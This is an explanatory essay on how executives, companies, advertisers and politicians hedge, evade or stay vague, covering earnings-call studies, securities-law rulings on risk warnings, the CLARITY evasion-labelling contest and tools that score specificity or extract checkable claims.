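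Executives were more likely to withhold an answer when it could help a competitor. Questions that named a product, company or regulator were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a non-answer than other questions on the same call, and the gap was slightly larger in competitive industries. Companies that were about to raise money gave fewer non-answers overall but became less willing to answer questions about future performance, perhaps because investors who buy new shares because of a forecast may sue if it fails. Companies in financial trouble also gave fewer non-answers after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, when they suddenly needed investors' help. The published version, *Non-Answers During Conference Calls* (2021), also reports that executives give more non-answers to hostile or complicated questions and to questions about performance, especially when the news is poor.

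So executives seem to choose when to keep quiet, though their reasons aren't always bad. When an analyst asked the head of Monster Beverage about a new rival in 2020, he said it would be inappropriate to disclose his plans, "but rest assured, we do have plans". If he had answered fully, the rival would have known what to expect. An open refusal is also less misleading than an evasive hedge, because the analyst knows she hasn't been given an answer.

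Wöbbeking's *Analysis of earnings calls* reports that, in a study of 1.2 million answers, share prices fell shortly after executives dodged questions or gave muddled answers, and insurance against a further fall became more expensive. The bad news that prompted the question may explain some of the initial drop.

### Executives who say "probably"

An executive can also answer a question but hedge the answer. In *CEO Clarity* (2017, revised 2021), Dzieliński, Wagner and Zeckhauser counted words such as "approximately", "probably" and "maybe" in 105,399 calls by US companies between 2003 and 2015 to find out whether some chief executives are habitually vague and whether the stock market reacts.

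A chief executive might say "probably" often because the business is uncertain, so Dzieliński and colleagues compared two parts of the same call. Several people check the opening presentation before the executive reads it, but he has to improvise his answers to analysts. A confusing quarter should add hedges to both parts, while a personal habit should show mostly in the answers. They estimated each executive's habit from his answers, after adjusting for the hedges in his presentation, the wording of the questions and the company's recent results.

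They also looked at executives who changed jobs. The table shows how strongly the executives' rate of hedging before the change correlated with their rate after it. A value of 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| | Same company, new chief executive (1,578 cases) | Same chief executive, new company (68 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Answers | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The presentation style mostly stays with the company, while the style of the answers mostly goes with the executive. The second column is based on only 68 people, but it supports the idea that vague talk is partly a personal habit.

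Share prices moved slightly more, up or down, after calls by clear speakers. The extra movement was 0.09 per cent of the share price for an executive one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) clearer than average. When a typical company replaced a vague speaker with a clear one, its value also rose by about $77 million, assuming a typical difference in clarity. Yet clear speakers' companies did no better on the usual measures of operating performance, and the speakers themselves were paid no more.

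An earlier version, *Straight Talkers and Vague Talkers* (2017), reported that markets reacted less, and more slowly, to vague executives. The 2021 revision found no difference in how prices drifted after the call. That supports the view that investors get less information from vague speakers, rather than just needing longer to work out what they meant.

It's less clear that the vague speakers were evading anything. Dzieliński and colleagues illustrate their measure with a call by Collectors Universe, which authenticates coins. An analyst asked what share of the coin revenue came from gold, and the finance chief said it was "probably somewhere around 20%". The chief executive added that the share could change a lot between quarters, depending on which coin programmes were under way. These are good hedges because they told the analyst that the number was rough and why it might change, but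 a word count doesn't distinguish them from bad ones.

### Why finance needed its own word lists

The words in that count came from *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, in which Loughran and McDonald (2011) made word lists for 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Many researchers had been judging the tone of these reports with a Harvard dictionary made for psychology and sociology. In 50,115 reports, Loughran and McDonald found that almost three-quarters of the words the dictionary counted as negative, such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", aren't usually negative in finance. The dictionary also counted "vice", which in a 10-K mostly refers to vice-presidents.

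Such mistakes can also make a whole industry look negative. The word "cancer" is common in drug companies' reports, where it may refer to a disease the company is trying to cure. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, the word "mine" alone made up more than a quarter of the words counted as negative.

Loughran and McDonald therefore looked at every word that appeared in at least 5 per cent of the reports and sorted them by what they probably meant there. They listed 285 uncertainty words, such as "approximate", "depend" and "fluctuate", and 27 weak modals, such as "could", "might" and "possibly". They made the lists long partly so that managers couldn't easily avoid the words. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) now also includes words from earnings calls.

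Loughran and McDonald found that companies whose reports contained more uncertainty words or weak modals had slightly lower share returns in the four days from the filing, and their share prices swung more over the following year. They found the same pattern for strong modals, such as "will", "must" and "always", which are close to the opposite of hedges, so the results are weak evidence that investors disliked the hedges themselves.

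Later studies using these lists have mixed findings. *Annual Report Readability, Tone Ambiguity, and the Cost of Borrowing* links uncertain words and weak modals to stricter terms on bank loans. Kim (2018) links them to more accurate analyst forecasts and finds that companies with volatile businesses use more of them. Both results make sense if many of the hedges are honest, because lenders charge more for risky businesses and analysts can forecast better when companies admit the risk.

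Cookson, Moon and Noh (2020), in *Imprecise and Informative*, took words and phrases from 433 sentences tagged on Wikipedia for weasel wording and counted them in company reports from 1997 to 2015. Reports with more of this language predicted higher returns over the next ten weeks, with no later reversal, and insiders at those companies bought more shares. If companies had been using it to hide bad news, their shares would probably have done badly once the truth came out. Cookson and colleagues think the imprecise words often describe promising work that isn't finished, such as a drug in clinical trials.

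An imprecise word isn't necessarily evasive. The most frequent vague words in company reports include "other" and "various", which can be ordinary there. A phrase that deserves a tag for vagueness in an encyclopedia may be harmless in an annual report, just as "liability" is harmless there because it is a standard accounting term.

### How a careful warning earns protection

Investors who think a company misled them can sue, and US law gives companies a reason to hedge well. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts. A company is generally not liable to investors for a forecast that turns out wrong if it identifies the statement as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results different. Even without such a warning, investors have to prove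 that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false. The protection covers private lawsuits, not cases brought by the SEC.

Suppose a bicycle maker forecasts that its sales will grow by 10 per cent next year. It could add either of these warnings:

- "Actual results may differ because of economic conditions, competition and other factors."
- "One factory makes 60 per cent of our frames, and its workers will vote in May on whether to strike."

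The first warning is true, but any company could print it in any year, so an investor learns nothing from it about this forecast. She learns from the second how the forecast might fail and when to look for trouble. The congressional committee that settled the law's final wording said boilerplate warnings like the first wouldn't be enough.

However, the company doesn't have to say how likely the strike is. The law requires the hedge to be specific, and a judge can check that more easily than whether it matches the company's private doubts.

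A warning also has to be honest when the company gives it. If the workers were already on strike, "may strike" would be worse than no warning, because readers would think the strike hadn't started. In 1996, a federal judge in New York compared this kind of warning to telling a friend on a hike that there might be a ditch ahead when you know the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

### Warning that something "could" happen when it already has

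Annual reports contain a section on "risk factors", which usually says that the company could suffer if some bad event occurs. Bloomberg Law's *Treat Risk Disclosures as Opinions to Clean Up Fraud Challenges* explains that investors increasingly sue because the event had already occurred and the company didn't mention it.

The best-known case involves Facebook. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. According to the shareholders' complaint, as described in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Facebook privately asked for the data to be deleted and heard that it had been. Its annual report for 2016 still presented misuse of users' data as a purely hypothetical risk. After the scandal broke in March 2018, Facebook's share price fell and shareholders,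 including Amalgamated Bank, sued.

A district court dismissed the investors' case against Facebook, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived part of it in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). The judges followed an earlier ruling in a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which allows investors to proceed if they plausibly allege that a company warned that a risk "could" occur when it already had. The court decided only that part of the complaint was good enough to continue, and did not find that Facebook had misled anyone.

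The companies mainly argue that readers know what a risk section is for. Morrison (2024), in *US Supreme Court Dismisses Risk Factor Disclosure*, describes a brief in which the Society for Corporate Governance pointed out that companies report past data breaches and lawsuits in other parts of the 10-K. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, takes a similar view. As the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) summarises it, the future tense alone wouldn't lead a reasonable investor to infer anything about the present.

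They also worry that after a disaster, investors can search old reports for a warning about it and sue on the grounds that the warning should have said more. Rubens, Kramer and Liu (2025) argue in *Takeaways from the Supreme Court's Recent Decision to "DIG" Two Securities Cases* that the Ninth Circuit has given investors' lawyers a plan for such suits. If companies responded by listing every past incident, investors might miss the important ones, much as doctors learn to ignore a radiologist's routine warnings.

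The US Justice Department supported the shareholders in a brief to the Supreme Court, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's approach didn't create an undue risk of excessive disclosure. Facebook's narrower defence was that it had warned about harm to its business, and no such harm was certain when it filed the report. The department replied that a warning can mislead by leaving out an earlier incident, even if it isn't clear that the incident will hurt the company.

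Saying that something "could" happen when it already has seems misleading when the past event would change what readers expect and they have no good reason to know about it. A supermarket that writes "theft could reduce our profits" doesn't deceive anyone, because everyone knows that people steal from shops. But few investors would have assumed that a consultancy already had data on tens of millions of Facebook users, although the *Guardian* had reported part of the story in 2015. This test is harder to apply than a rule about verb tenses, but it is fairer to both companies and investors.

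The Supreme Court heard the case on 6 November 2024 and then declined to decide it. Its *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) says only that the Court should not have taken the appeal. Coyne's *Facebook v. Amalgamated Bank* (2025) notes that lower courts got no guidance on how to judge such warnings. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force, and Mann's *Justices dismiss Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data breach dispute* explains that the shareholders could therefore continue their suit. In February 2026, the district judge dismissed part of their latest complaint and let the rest proceed.

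In another case, against the exercise-bike company Peloton, the same wording was acceptable in one report but possibly misleading in later ones. Peloton warned in May, August and November 2021 that it might end up with too much inventory, according to Mondaq's *Potential Liability for Failure to Update Hypothetical Risk Factor Disclosure*. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, accepted the May warning. It let investors challenge the two later ones because they alleged that by late August, inventory had already piled up and Peloton had cut prices in response.

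The Ninth Circuit went further in February 2026, in a case against the toy company Funko. Investors said Funko had described trouble managing its inventory as a future risk when it was already having that trouble. The district court had ruled that the safe harbour protected these warnings, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally supports business. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, ruling that the safe harbour doesn't protect a warning about the future if it implies something false about the present.

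In April, the Washington Legal Foundation asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case. It objected that the ruling punishes companies for how they disclose risks, when the SEC requires them to disclose those risks. Companies choose the wording, however, which weakens the objection. Funko could have written "we have had problems managing our stock, and they may get worse." It is harder for companies to decide which past problems are big enough to mention.

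For now, the answer depends partly on where investors sue. Alston & Bird note that even the Second and Ninth Circuits, which accept the theory, often dismiss these cases because investors don't give enough detail. Most enforcement will probably come through private lawsuits since, according to *Forward-Looking Statements* (2026), the SEC is unlikely to make such warnings a high priority at present.

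Bloomberg Law's commentary suggests treating risk warnings as opinions. The Supreme Court set out a test for opinions in a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare. Under that test, a company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer may mislead investors, even if it is sincere, because investors will assume the belief has a proper basis. By the same reasoning, investors who read that a breach "could" happen might reasonably assume that the company would tell them if it knew a large one had already happened.

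### "The best" and "up to 47 per cent"

In advertising, a company can sometimes protect itself by being less specific. Courts call vague praise such as "the best coffee in town" puffery, and generally don't let people sue over it because they assume no sensible customer relies on it. In 2000, a US appeals court ruled that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but not when the company used it alongside specific comparisons with Pizza Hut's sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the comparisons influenced customers.

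Courts also apply this rule, that vague praise is too imprecise to sue over, in securities cases. A chief executive who calls his company's prospects "excellent" is often less likely to be held liable than one who gives a figure. The rule keeps judges from having to decide matters of opinion, such as whose coffee is best, but it also encourages companies to make claims that nobody can check.

There are limits to what a company can dismiss as puffery. In the 1890s, the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company promised £100 to anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza. When Louisa Carlill caught it and asked for the money, the company said the promise was a mere puff. The English Court of Appeal made it pay. The advertisement gave an exact sum and conditions, and said the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was serious.

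A claim worded with "up to" gives the maximum but not the minimum or the average. If ten households install new windows, one might cut its heating bill by 47 per cent and the other nine by 15 per cent. "Save up to 47 per cent" would be strictly true, but the average saving would be about 18 per cent.

In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, published a test of how people read "up to" claims. Manoj Hastak and Dennis Murphy used three versions of an advertisement for replacement windows. One said the windows would save "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills, another left out "up to", and a third kept it but added what the average owner saved. The FTC concluded that many people who see an "up to" claim expect to get the maximum. Stating the average addresses that mistake directly, because readers don't have to guess it.

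Earlier that year, the FTC had settled with five window companies that it accused of exaggerating savings. The settlements allowed them to use "up to" only if they could show that all or almost all customers were likely to save the maximum. A company whose windows save most people 15 per cent would have to drop "up to" and could instead say "most of our customers save about 15 per cent".

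## How do politicians avoid answering, and do voters punish it?

No agency makes politicians back up their promises the way the FTC made window companies back up their savings claims. If a candidate says she will "look at" taxes, only voters, journalists and rivals can press her to be specific. Candidates would have good reason to avoid vagueness if these groups reliably punished it, but many are vague, and there is some evidence that they lose little by it.

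### How a vague candidate can win

*The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, treats a vague candidate as a lottery over policies. Voters don't know which policy they will get, but they have some idea of the odds, and whether they like the lottery depends on how they feel about risk.

Suppose a council could open its library for anything from 0 to 10 hours on Sundays, and three voters want 0, 5 and 10 hours. One candidate promises 5. Her rival says only that he will "do what's right for the library", and voters think he is equally likely to choose 0 or 10. The voter who wants 5 hours prefers the clear candidate. For each of the other two, her policy is five hours off, while his is equally likely to be exactly right or ten hours off. If being ten hours off feels less than twice as bad as being five hours off, both will vote for the vague candidate, and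 he wins by two votes to one. If it feels more than twice as bad, the clear candidate wins all three votes.

If every voter dislikes risk, a vague candidate can't beat a rival who promises the median policy, the one with as many voters on one side as on the other. Each voter would rather be certain of getting the average of the policies the vague candidate might adopt than gamble on which one he'll choose, and a majority would rather have the median than that average.

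In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling used survey experiments to vary how precisely candidates stated their positions. On average, vagueness didn't put voters off and may even have attracted them. When candidates had no party labels, vagueness appealed to people who liked risk or were neutral about it, and to people who were unsure what policy they wanted.

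Party labels made voters more favourable to vagueness. People assumed that a vague candidate from their own party held views close to theirs, but they didn't assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party. Voters can do this without liking risk, simply by filling in the missing details with what they hope for. That makes them even more generous than the buyer who assumed that a silent piano dealer had an average piano.

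These were survey questions, though, and in a real campaign a rival can tell voters what she thinks the vagueness is hiding.

### When every direct answer is costly

In *Political equivocation* (1988), the psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues argued that people equivocate, or answer unclearly, because of their situation, not their character. Suppose a friend gives a dull talk and asks how it went. "Badly" would hurt him and "very well" would be a lie, so an honest person might say, "You'd obviously done a lot of work." In the researchers' experiments, people gave vaguer answers when every direct answer had a drawback than when they could give a harmless one.

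Politicians often face questions to which any direct answer could lose them support. In October 2020, reporters asked Joe Biden, then the Democratic candidate for president, whether he would add judges to the US Supreme Court. Saying yes could have lost him moderate voters, and saying no could have angered Democrats who wanted the change. He said that people would know his position after the election.

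Peter Bull, a British psychologist, applied this theory to political interviews. He argued that many questions threaten the image of a politician, or of the politician's party or allies, whatever the answer. If so, politicians of different parties should equivocate at similar rates. Bull and Kate Mayer studied interviews from the 1987 British election with Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister, and Neil Kinnock, the Labour leader. Each failed to reply to more than half of the questions.

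*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Bull, which found that politicians gave clear answers to 39 to 46 per cent of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70 to 89 per cent for other people. The gap may reflect the questions rather than a natural tendency to evade, because interviewers seldom ask nurses or athletes questions that could divide their supporters. A fair comparison would put equally awkward questions to both groups.

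The theory is less convincing as an excuse. A candidate who has promised commuters a new road and promised residents along the route that it won't be built can't answer a question about the road without losing votes, but she created that problem herself by making both promises.

### Which dodges do listeners notice?

A politician can also answer a different question from the one asked. *The Artful Dodger* (2011), by Todd Rogers and Michael Norton, reports four studies of whether listeners notice. Rogers and Norton recorded a speaker's answer about health care and attached it to different questions, as if he were in a political debate. Listeners often missed the dodge when the question was on a related subject, such as illegal drugs, and they rated the speaker no worse for it. They noticed more often when the question was about something very different, such as terrorism.

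Rogers and Norton think listeners miss dodges because they are usually busy deciding whether they like the speaker, and don't check whether he is answering the question. Listeners caught more dodges when the researchers told them to judge the relevance of the answers, or kept the question on the screen while the speaker talked. Listeners who were guided to notice a dodge also rated the speaker more negatively, so people do punish dodging when they notice it.

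In another of the studies, listeners preferred a speaker who answered a similar question fluently over one who answered the question they were asked haltingly. A politician who needs time to think about a hard question may therefore do better by reciting a prepared answer to an easier one.

Broadcasters could help viewers notice an evasion by displaying the question, and an interviewer can get a similar effect by repeating it. In May 1997, the BBC's Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a Conservative who had just lost office as home secretary, whether he had threatened to overrule the head of the prison service. Howard explained what he had and hadn't been entitled to do, so Paxman asked again, about a dozen times in all. Howard said in 2004 that he hadn't made the threat.

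### Nine kinds of answer

Counting evasions by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to train software to do it. Thomas and colleagues built a collection of labelled answers called CLARITY and used it for a 2026 contest at SemEval, an annual set of language-processing competitions. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Stefan and Nisioi, 2026) reports that the collection has 3,756 question-and-answer pairs from 287 White House interview transcripts dated 2006 to 2023. The presidents interviewed are George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

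Interviewers often ask several things at once, so Thomas and colleagues used ChatGPT to split such questions into parts. Three people, supervised by an expert in political science, checked the results and labelled the answer to each part. They judged how clearly the president had answered, not whether he meant to mislead.

Each answer has one of three clarity levels and one of nine narrower labels. The table illustrates the labels with invented replies to the question "Will you close Northfield Hospital?" The last column shows the number of answers with each label among the 3,448 question-answer pairs set aside for training software.

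| Clarity level | Label | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Yes, in March." | 1,052 |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "From March, its patients will go to the city hospital." | 488 |
| Ambivalent | General | "Some hospitals in the region will have to close." | 386 |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "The maternity ward will close." | 79 |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Northfield has wonderful nurses, and we've just raised their pay." | 381 |
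| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Unemployment is at its lowest for ten years." | 706 |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I'm not going to discuss that today." | 145 |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know." | 119 |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean the whole hospital?" | 92 |

A deflection starts on the subject and then moves to a different point, while a dodge ignores the question from the start. Stefan and Nisioi give a real example of a dodge, in which an interviewer asked a president how a development would change Finland's place in the world, and the president began by explaining the context of something he had said earlier.

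"I don't know" counts as clear because, like an executive's open refusal, it can't be mistaken for an answer. "Ambivalent" covers any response that leaves the listener unsure, even if the speaker was trying to help, so counting ambivalent responses doesn't measure how often speakers evade questions.

About 59 per cent of the answers in the training set are ambivalent, 31 per cent are clear replies and 10 per cent are clear non-replies. Obama gave clear replies 22 per cent of the time, Trump 33 per cent, Bush 34 per cent and Biden 37 per cent. The presidents faced different questions, so these figures can't be used to rank them by honesty. Obama, for example, got more multi-part questions, which tend to get less clear answers.

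### How often do people and software agree?

All three annotators labelled the same 317 pairs, so Thomas and colleagues could measure their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Stefan and Nisioi report a kappa of 0.64 for the three clarity levels and 0.48 for the nine labels. Because so many answers are ambivalent, two annotators would agree on the clarity level about half the time by chance. A kappa of 0.64 therefore means they agreed on roughly four answers in five.

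As with executives' non-answers, plain accuracy is misleading when one category dominates. In one test set, a program that called every answer ambivalent would have classified 206 of 308 answers correctly. The contest therefore used macro-F1, which averages the F-scores of all categories, counting rare ones as much as common ones. The same program scores only 0.27 on that measure.

For the contest, Thomas and colleagues labelled 237 new pairs from another 43 interviews. The TeleAI team won both parts, scoring 0.89 on the three clarity levels and 0.68 on the nine labels. The runners-up scored 0.85 and 0.61. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives the median clarity score as 0.72.

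Thomas and colleagues compared TeleAI's clarity score of 0.89 with 0.68 for the best earlier model, but that model had been tested on older pairs, which seem to be harder. In *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Sage and Greco (2026) ran the same GPT-5.2 system on both sets, and it scored 0.63 on the old pairs and 0.74 on the new ones. In *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Tan and Thien (2026) report that the organisers later revised the earlier model's scores to 0.82 for clarity and 0.57 for the nine labels. TeleAI still scores higher on both, but its lead on clarity is about a third of the original gap.

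The scoring for the nine labels was also generous. According to the website of SemEval's *CLARITY* contest, a program's label counted as correct if any one annotator had chosen it. On the older test pairs, Stefan and Nisioi's system matched at least one annotator 59 per cent of the time, but the majority's label only 44 per cent of the time.

TeleAI's program first labelled each answer, then derived the clarity level from the label, so that any "deflection" became "ambivalent". To assign the labels, it used a language model to separate the three kinds of non-reply from everything else, rechecked the doubtful cases, and sorted the remaining answers into the other six labels. Four of the top seven teams derived clarity from labels, and Thomas and colleagues think this gave them an advantage. Sage and Greco compared this method with choosing the clarity level directly, using otherwise similar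 models, and found almost no difference, so the winners' detailed instructions and repeated checks may have helped them more.

### Why "clear" and "ambivalent" are hard to separate

Software rarely confuses a refusal with a clear reply. The system in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Syed and Pedersen, 2026) misclassified 55 of 237 new question-answer pairs, but it never mistook a non-reply for a clear reply. In 36 of the 55 mistakes, it labelled a clear reply as ambivalent or an ambivalent reply as clear.

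Hedges caused some of this confusion. Syed and Pedersen give the example "We have increased funding, but we need to study the impact further", which their system would label clear because it detects the definite claim and misses the qualification. It would label "I believe we will consider raising funds" ambivalent because of the tentative wording, although Syed and Pedersen count it as a direct answer. Ambivalent is arguably the better label, since a politician who promises only to consider something hasn't said whether she will do it.

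The boundary also depends on how much a listener infers. If a minister says Northfield's patients will go to the city hospital from March, most people would take that as a yes, but under the CLARITY scheme it counts as only an implicit answer. Tan and Thien found that their best system mistook 42 per cent of implicit answers for explicit ones. It did well on the three kinds of non-reply, with F-scores from 0.72 to 1.00, although the test set contained few of them. It did worse on the five ambivalent labels, with F-scores from 0.13 to 0.32, and recognised only 19 per cent of dodges. Politicians tend to refuse in stock phrases such as "I can't comment on that", but a dodge can be about anything, so a program can recognise it only by comparing it with the question.

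People have trouble with the same answers. All three annotators chose the same narrow label for only 125 of the 308 older test pairs. Stefan and Nisioi's system matched their label on 58 per cent of those pairs, but on 32 per cent of the pairs where only two annotators agreed. Some of its "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of unclear answers. Thomas and colleagues warn against using a program's labels on their own as evidence about a politician. That seems right, especially as the annotators worked from transcripts and couldn't hear hesitation or see faces.

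### When vagueness keeps a negotiation alive

Politicians sometimes have a good reason not to be clear. A trade minister who announces the worst deal she would accept will probably be offered that deal. This justifies keeping her limit secret, but she can do that without misleading anyone by saying that she won't discuss it while talks continue. Under the CLARITY scheme, that answer would be classed as a clear non-reply.

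Vague wording is harder to judge when both sides of a negotiation have agreed to it. In the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, which largely ended three decades of conflict in Northern Ireland, the parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, could tell their supporters that the IRA would have to give up its weapons. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, could say it had promised only to try. The agreement might have lost one side's support if the clause had been more precise.

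But the vague clause only postponed the argument. Britain suspended the new power-sharing government in February 2000 because the IRA hadn't begun to disarm, and the IRA didn't finish until 2005. Most people would probably accept that delay in exchange for a peace agreement. The negotiators knew how little the clause guaranteed, but the voters who approved the agreement in a referendum may not have. If they interpreted it the way Tomz and Van Houweling's partisans interpreted vague positions, each side would have expected the outcome it wanted.

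## What makes a claim specific enough to check?

A promise like Sinn Féin's, to use "any influence" it had over the IRA, is hard to check because it gives so few details. Suppose a bicycle maker tells investors that "profits rose". It could add five kinds of detail, each either vague or specific:

| Detail | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "analysts say" | "our audited accounts show" |
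| Quantity | "rose strongly" | "rose 7.2%" |
| Time | "recently" | "in the third quarter, compared with the same quarter last year" |
| Place | "in key markets" | "in Germany" |
| Condition | "on an adjusted basis" | "leaving out the £4 million cost of closing our Leeds factory" |

A claim's details, such as amounts and dates, determine what would show it to be false. If a company writes "profits rose 7.2% in the third quarter", an investor can refute it with accounts that give any other figure for that quarter. To refute "profits rose", she would have to show that they fell or stayed level, and a company that hasn't named a period can often find one in which they rose.

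A claim can be specific enough to check without including every detail. "Water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain" gives no source, date or quantity, but anyone with a kettle and a thermometer can test it.

People can usually point to the words that make one text more specific than another. In *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators compared pairs of texts that differed in specificity and could identify the words responsible in 80 per cent of the pairs. Often the more specific text contained extra information. In other pairs it used a narrower word, such as "girls" instead of "children".

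### Specific but uncheckable, checkable but trivial

A very specific claim may be impossible to check, like the one about the king's eleven bad dreams. More often, only some people can check it. If the bicycle maker is family-owned and publishes no accounts, its accountant can verify the 7.2 per cent figure but its customers can't.

Other claims are easy to check but say almost nothing, such as "the company has customers". Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure how much a claim says by how many things it could describe:

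information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that kind).

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, 20,313 of them as born in London and 135,340 as born in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, while "is a person" scores 0 because it applies to everyone. The counts are rough, since far more than 20,313 people have been born in London, but they put the three claims in a sensible order.

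### Programs that score a sentence

Most automatic measures of specificity rely on wording alone. Li and Nenkova's Speciteller (2015), an early and influential program, was trained mainly on news and scores a sentence from 0 (general) to 1 (specific). According to *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (2026), such programs build on an older idea from search engines, that a word found in few documents usually narrows a topic more than a common one.

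A specificity score may not mean the same thing in other kinds of language as it does in news. When *Predicting Specificity in Classroom Discussion* (2019) applied Speciteller to students' remarks, the best cut-offs were 0.02 and 0.78, so a remark that scored 0.03 counted as moderately specific. *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (2018) describes a program that adapts to tweets and reviews without labelled examples of them.

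Length also affects the ratings. *Granuscore* (2026) reports that longer sentences rate as more specific in tweets, film reviews, business reviews and news, with the strongest effect in tweets. This is reasonable because details take up space, but a writer can probably raise his score by padding. The programs also can't check whether the bicycle maker took its 7.2 per cent from the accounts or made it up.

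ClaimBuster (Hassan et al., 2017) instead ranks sentences by how "check-worthy" they are, meaning whether the public would want to know if they are true. The ranking helps a fact-checker decide what to check in a two-hour debate, but check-worthiness depends on the audience. The bicycle maker's profits matter to its shareholders and to hardly anyone else. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) call check-worthiness subjective and consider only whether evidence could show a statement to be true or false.

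### Splitting a text into claims

A single sentence may contain several claims, some true and some false, so FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a biography into single facts. It checks each fact against Wikipedia and reports the share that are correct (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Factuality on Demand*). "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" contains her nationality, profession and date of birth. If only the date were wrong, the sentence would score two out of three.

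Jiang, Liu and Van Durme note in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) that trivial claims can distort this score. Suppose a biography makes ten claims and five are false. If the writer adds ten more like "she was a person", the score rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but readers learn nothing new.

Splitting a sentence into claims also has no clear stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York could eventually yield the claim "California exists". This may be why the programs tested in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) did much better when researchers told them how many claims to find.

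Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify, which uses a language model to extract claims in four steps. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how Hale, a bicycle maker, is doing in Germany, and the chatbot answers, "Its impressive profits rose 7.2% in the third quarter. They will change it next year."

1. Claimify splits the answer into sentences and keeps the neighbouring sentences as context.
2. It removes anything that nobody could verify, such as "impressive". If nothing is left, it drops the sentence.
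3. It looks for ambiguity and asks whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. Nothing here settles who "they" are or what "it" is, so it discards the second sentence.
4. It breaks what remains into claims that make sense on their own and puts anything it inferred in brackets: "[Hale's] profits [in Germany] rose 7.2% in the third quarter."

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other programs on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The table gives their error rates.

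| Error | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that don't follow from the text | 1.0% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 10.9% |
| Verifiable details missed | 12.4% | 43.9% | 12.6% | 7.8% |
| Unverifiable details included | 11.2% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Claims whose verdict changes once the context is restored | 11.5% | 11.9% | 12.5% | 13.0% |

DnD misses the least because it extracts claims from almost everything, including opinions. It was right 63.7 per cent of the time, barely better than labelling every sentence as a factual claim, which would be right about 63 per cent of the time. VeriScore extracts claims so selectively that it misses nearly half of what a fact-checker could verify. Claimify strikes the best balance between missing verifiable claims and extracting unverifiable ones.

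None of the programs handles context well. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, a man called John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. If a program extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker may find evidence that he opposes regulating something else and reach the wrong verdict.

The results need some caution because Metropolitansky and Larson, who work for Microsoft, tested their own program on a single set of chatbot answers, and the same language model extracted the claims and did most of the judging. They checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with the model. Speeches and social media posts are also less tidy than chatbot answers. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) adapts Claimify's steps to social media posts and keeps the rule of discarding an ambiguous sentence even if part of it is clear.

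### Do companies with more to answer for say less?

Several studies have tested whether specific writing goes with accountability. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used software to count the names, places, dates and amounts in the risk warnings of US annual reports, and divided the total by the length of the text. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more of these details, and analysts could better judge how risky the companies were. A warning that names a factory and the month of a strike vote scores well, while a boilerplate warning scores close to zero, which is similar to the distinction in the safe-harbour rule. However, the measure counts details whether or not they are relevant, so a list of office addresses would also score well.

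Bingler and colleagues applied the idea to climate promises. As *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) describes their labels, a climate statement is specific if it contains a concrete commitment or a measurable target, and vague otherwise. Their cheap talk index is

vague commitments / all commitments.

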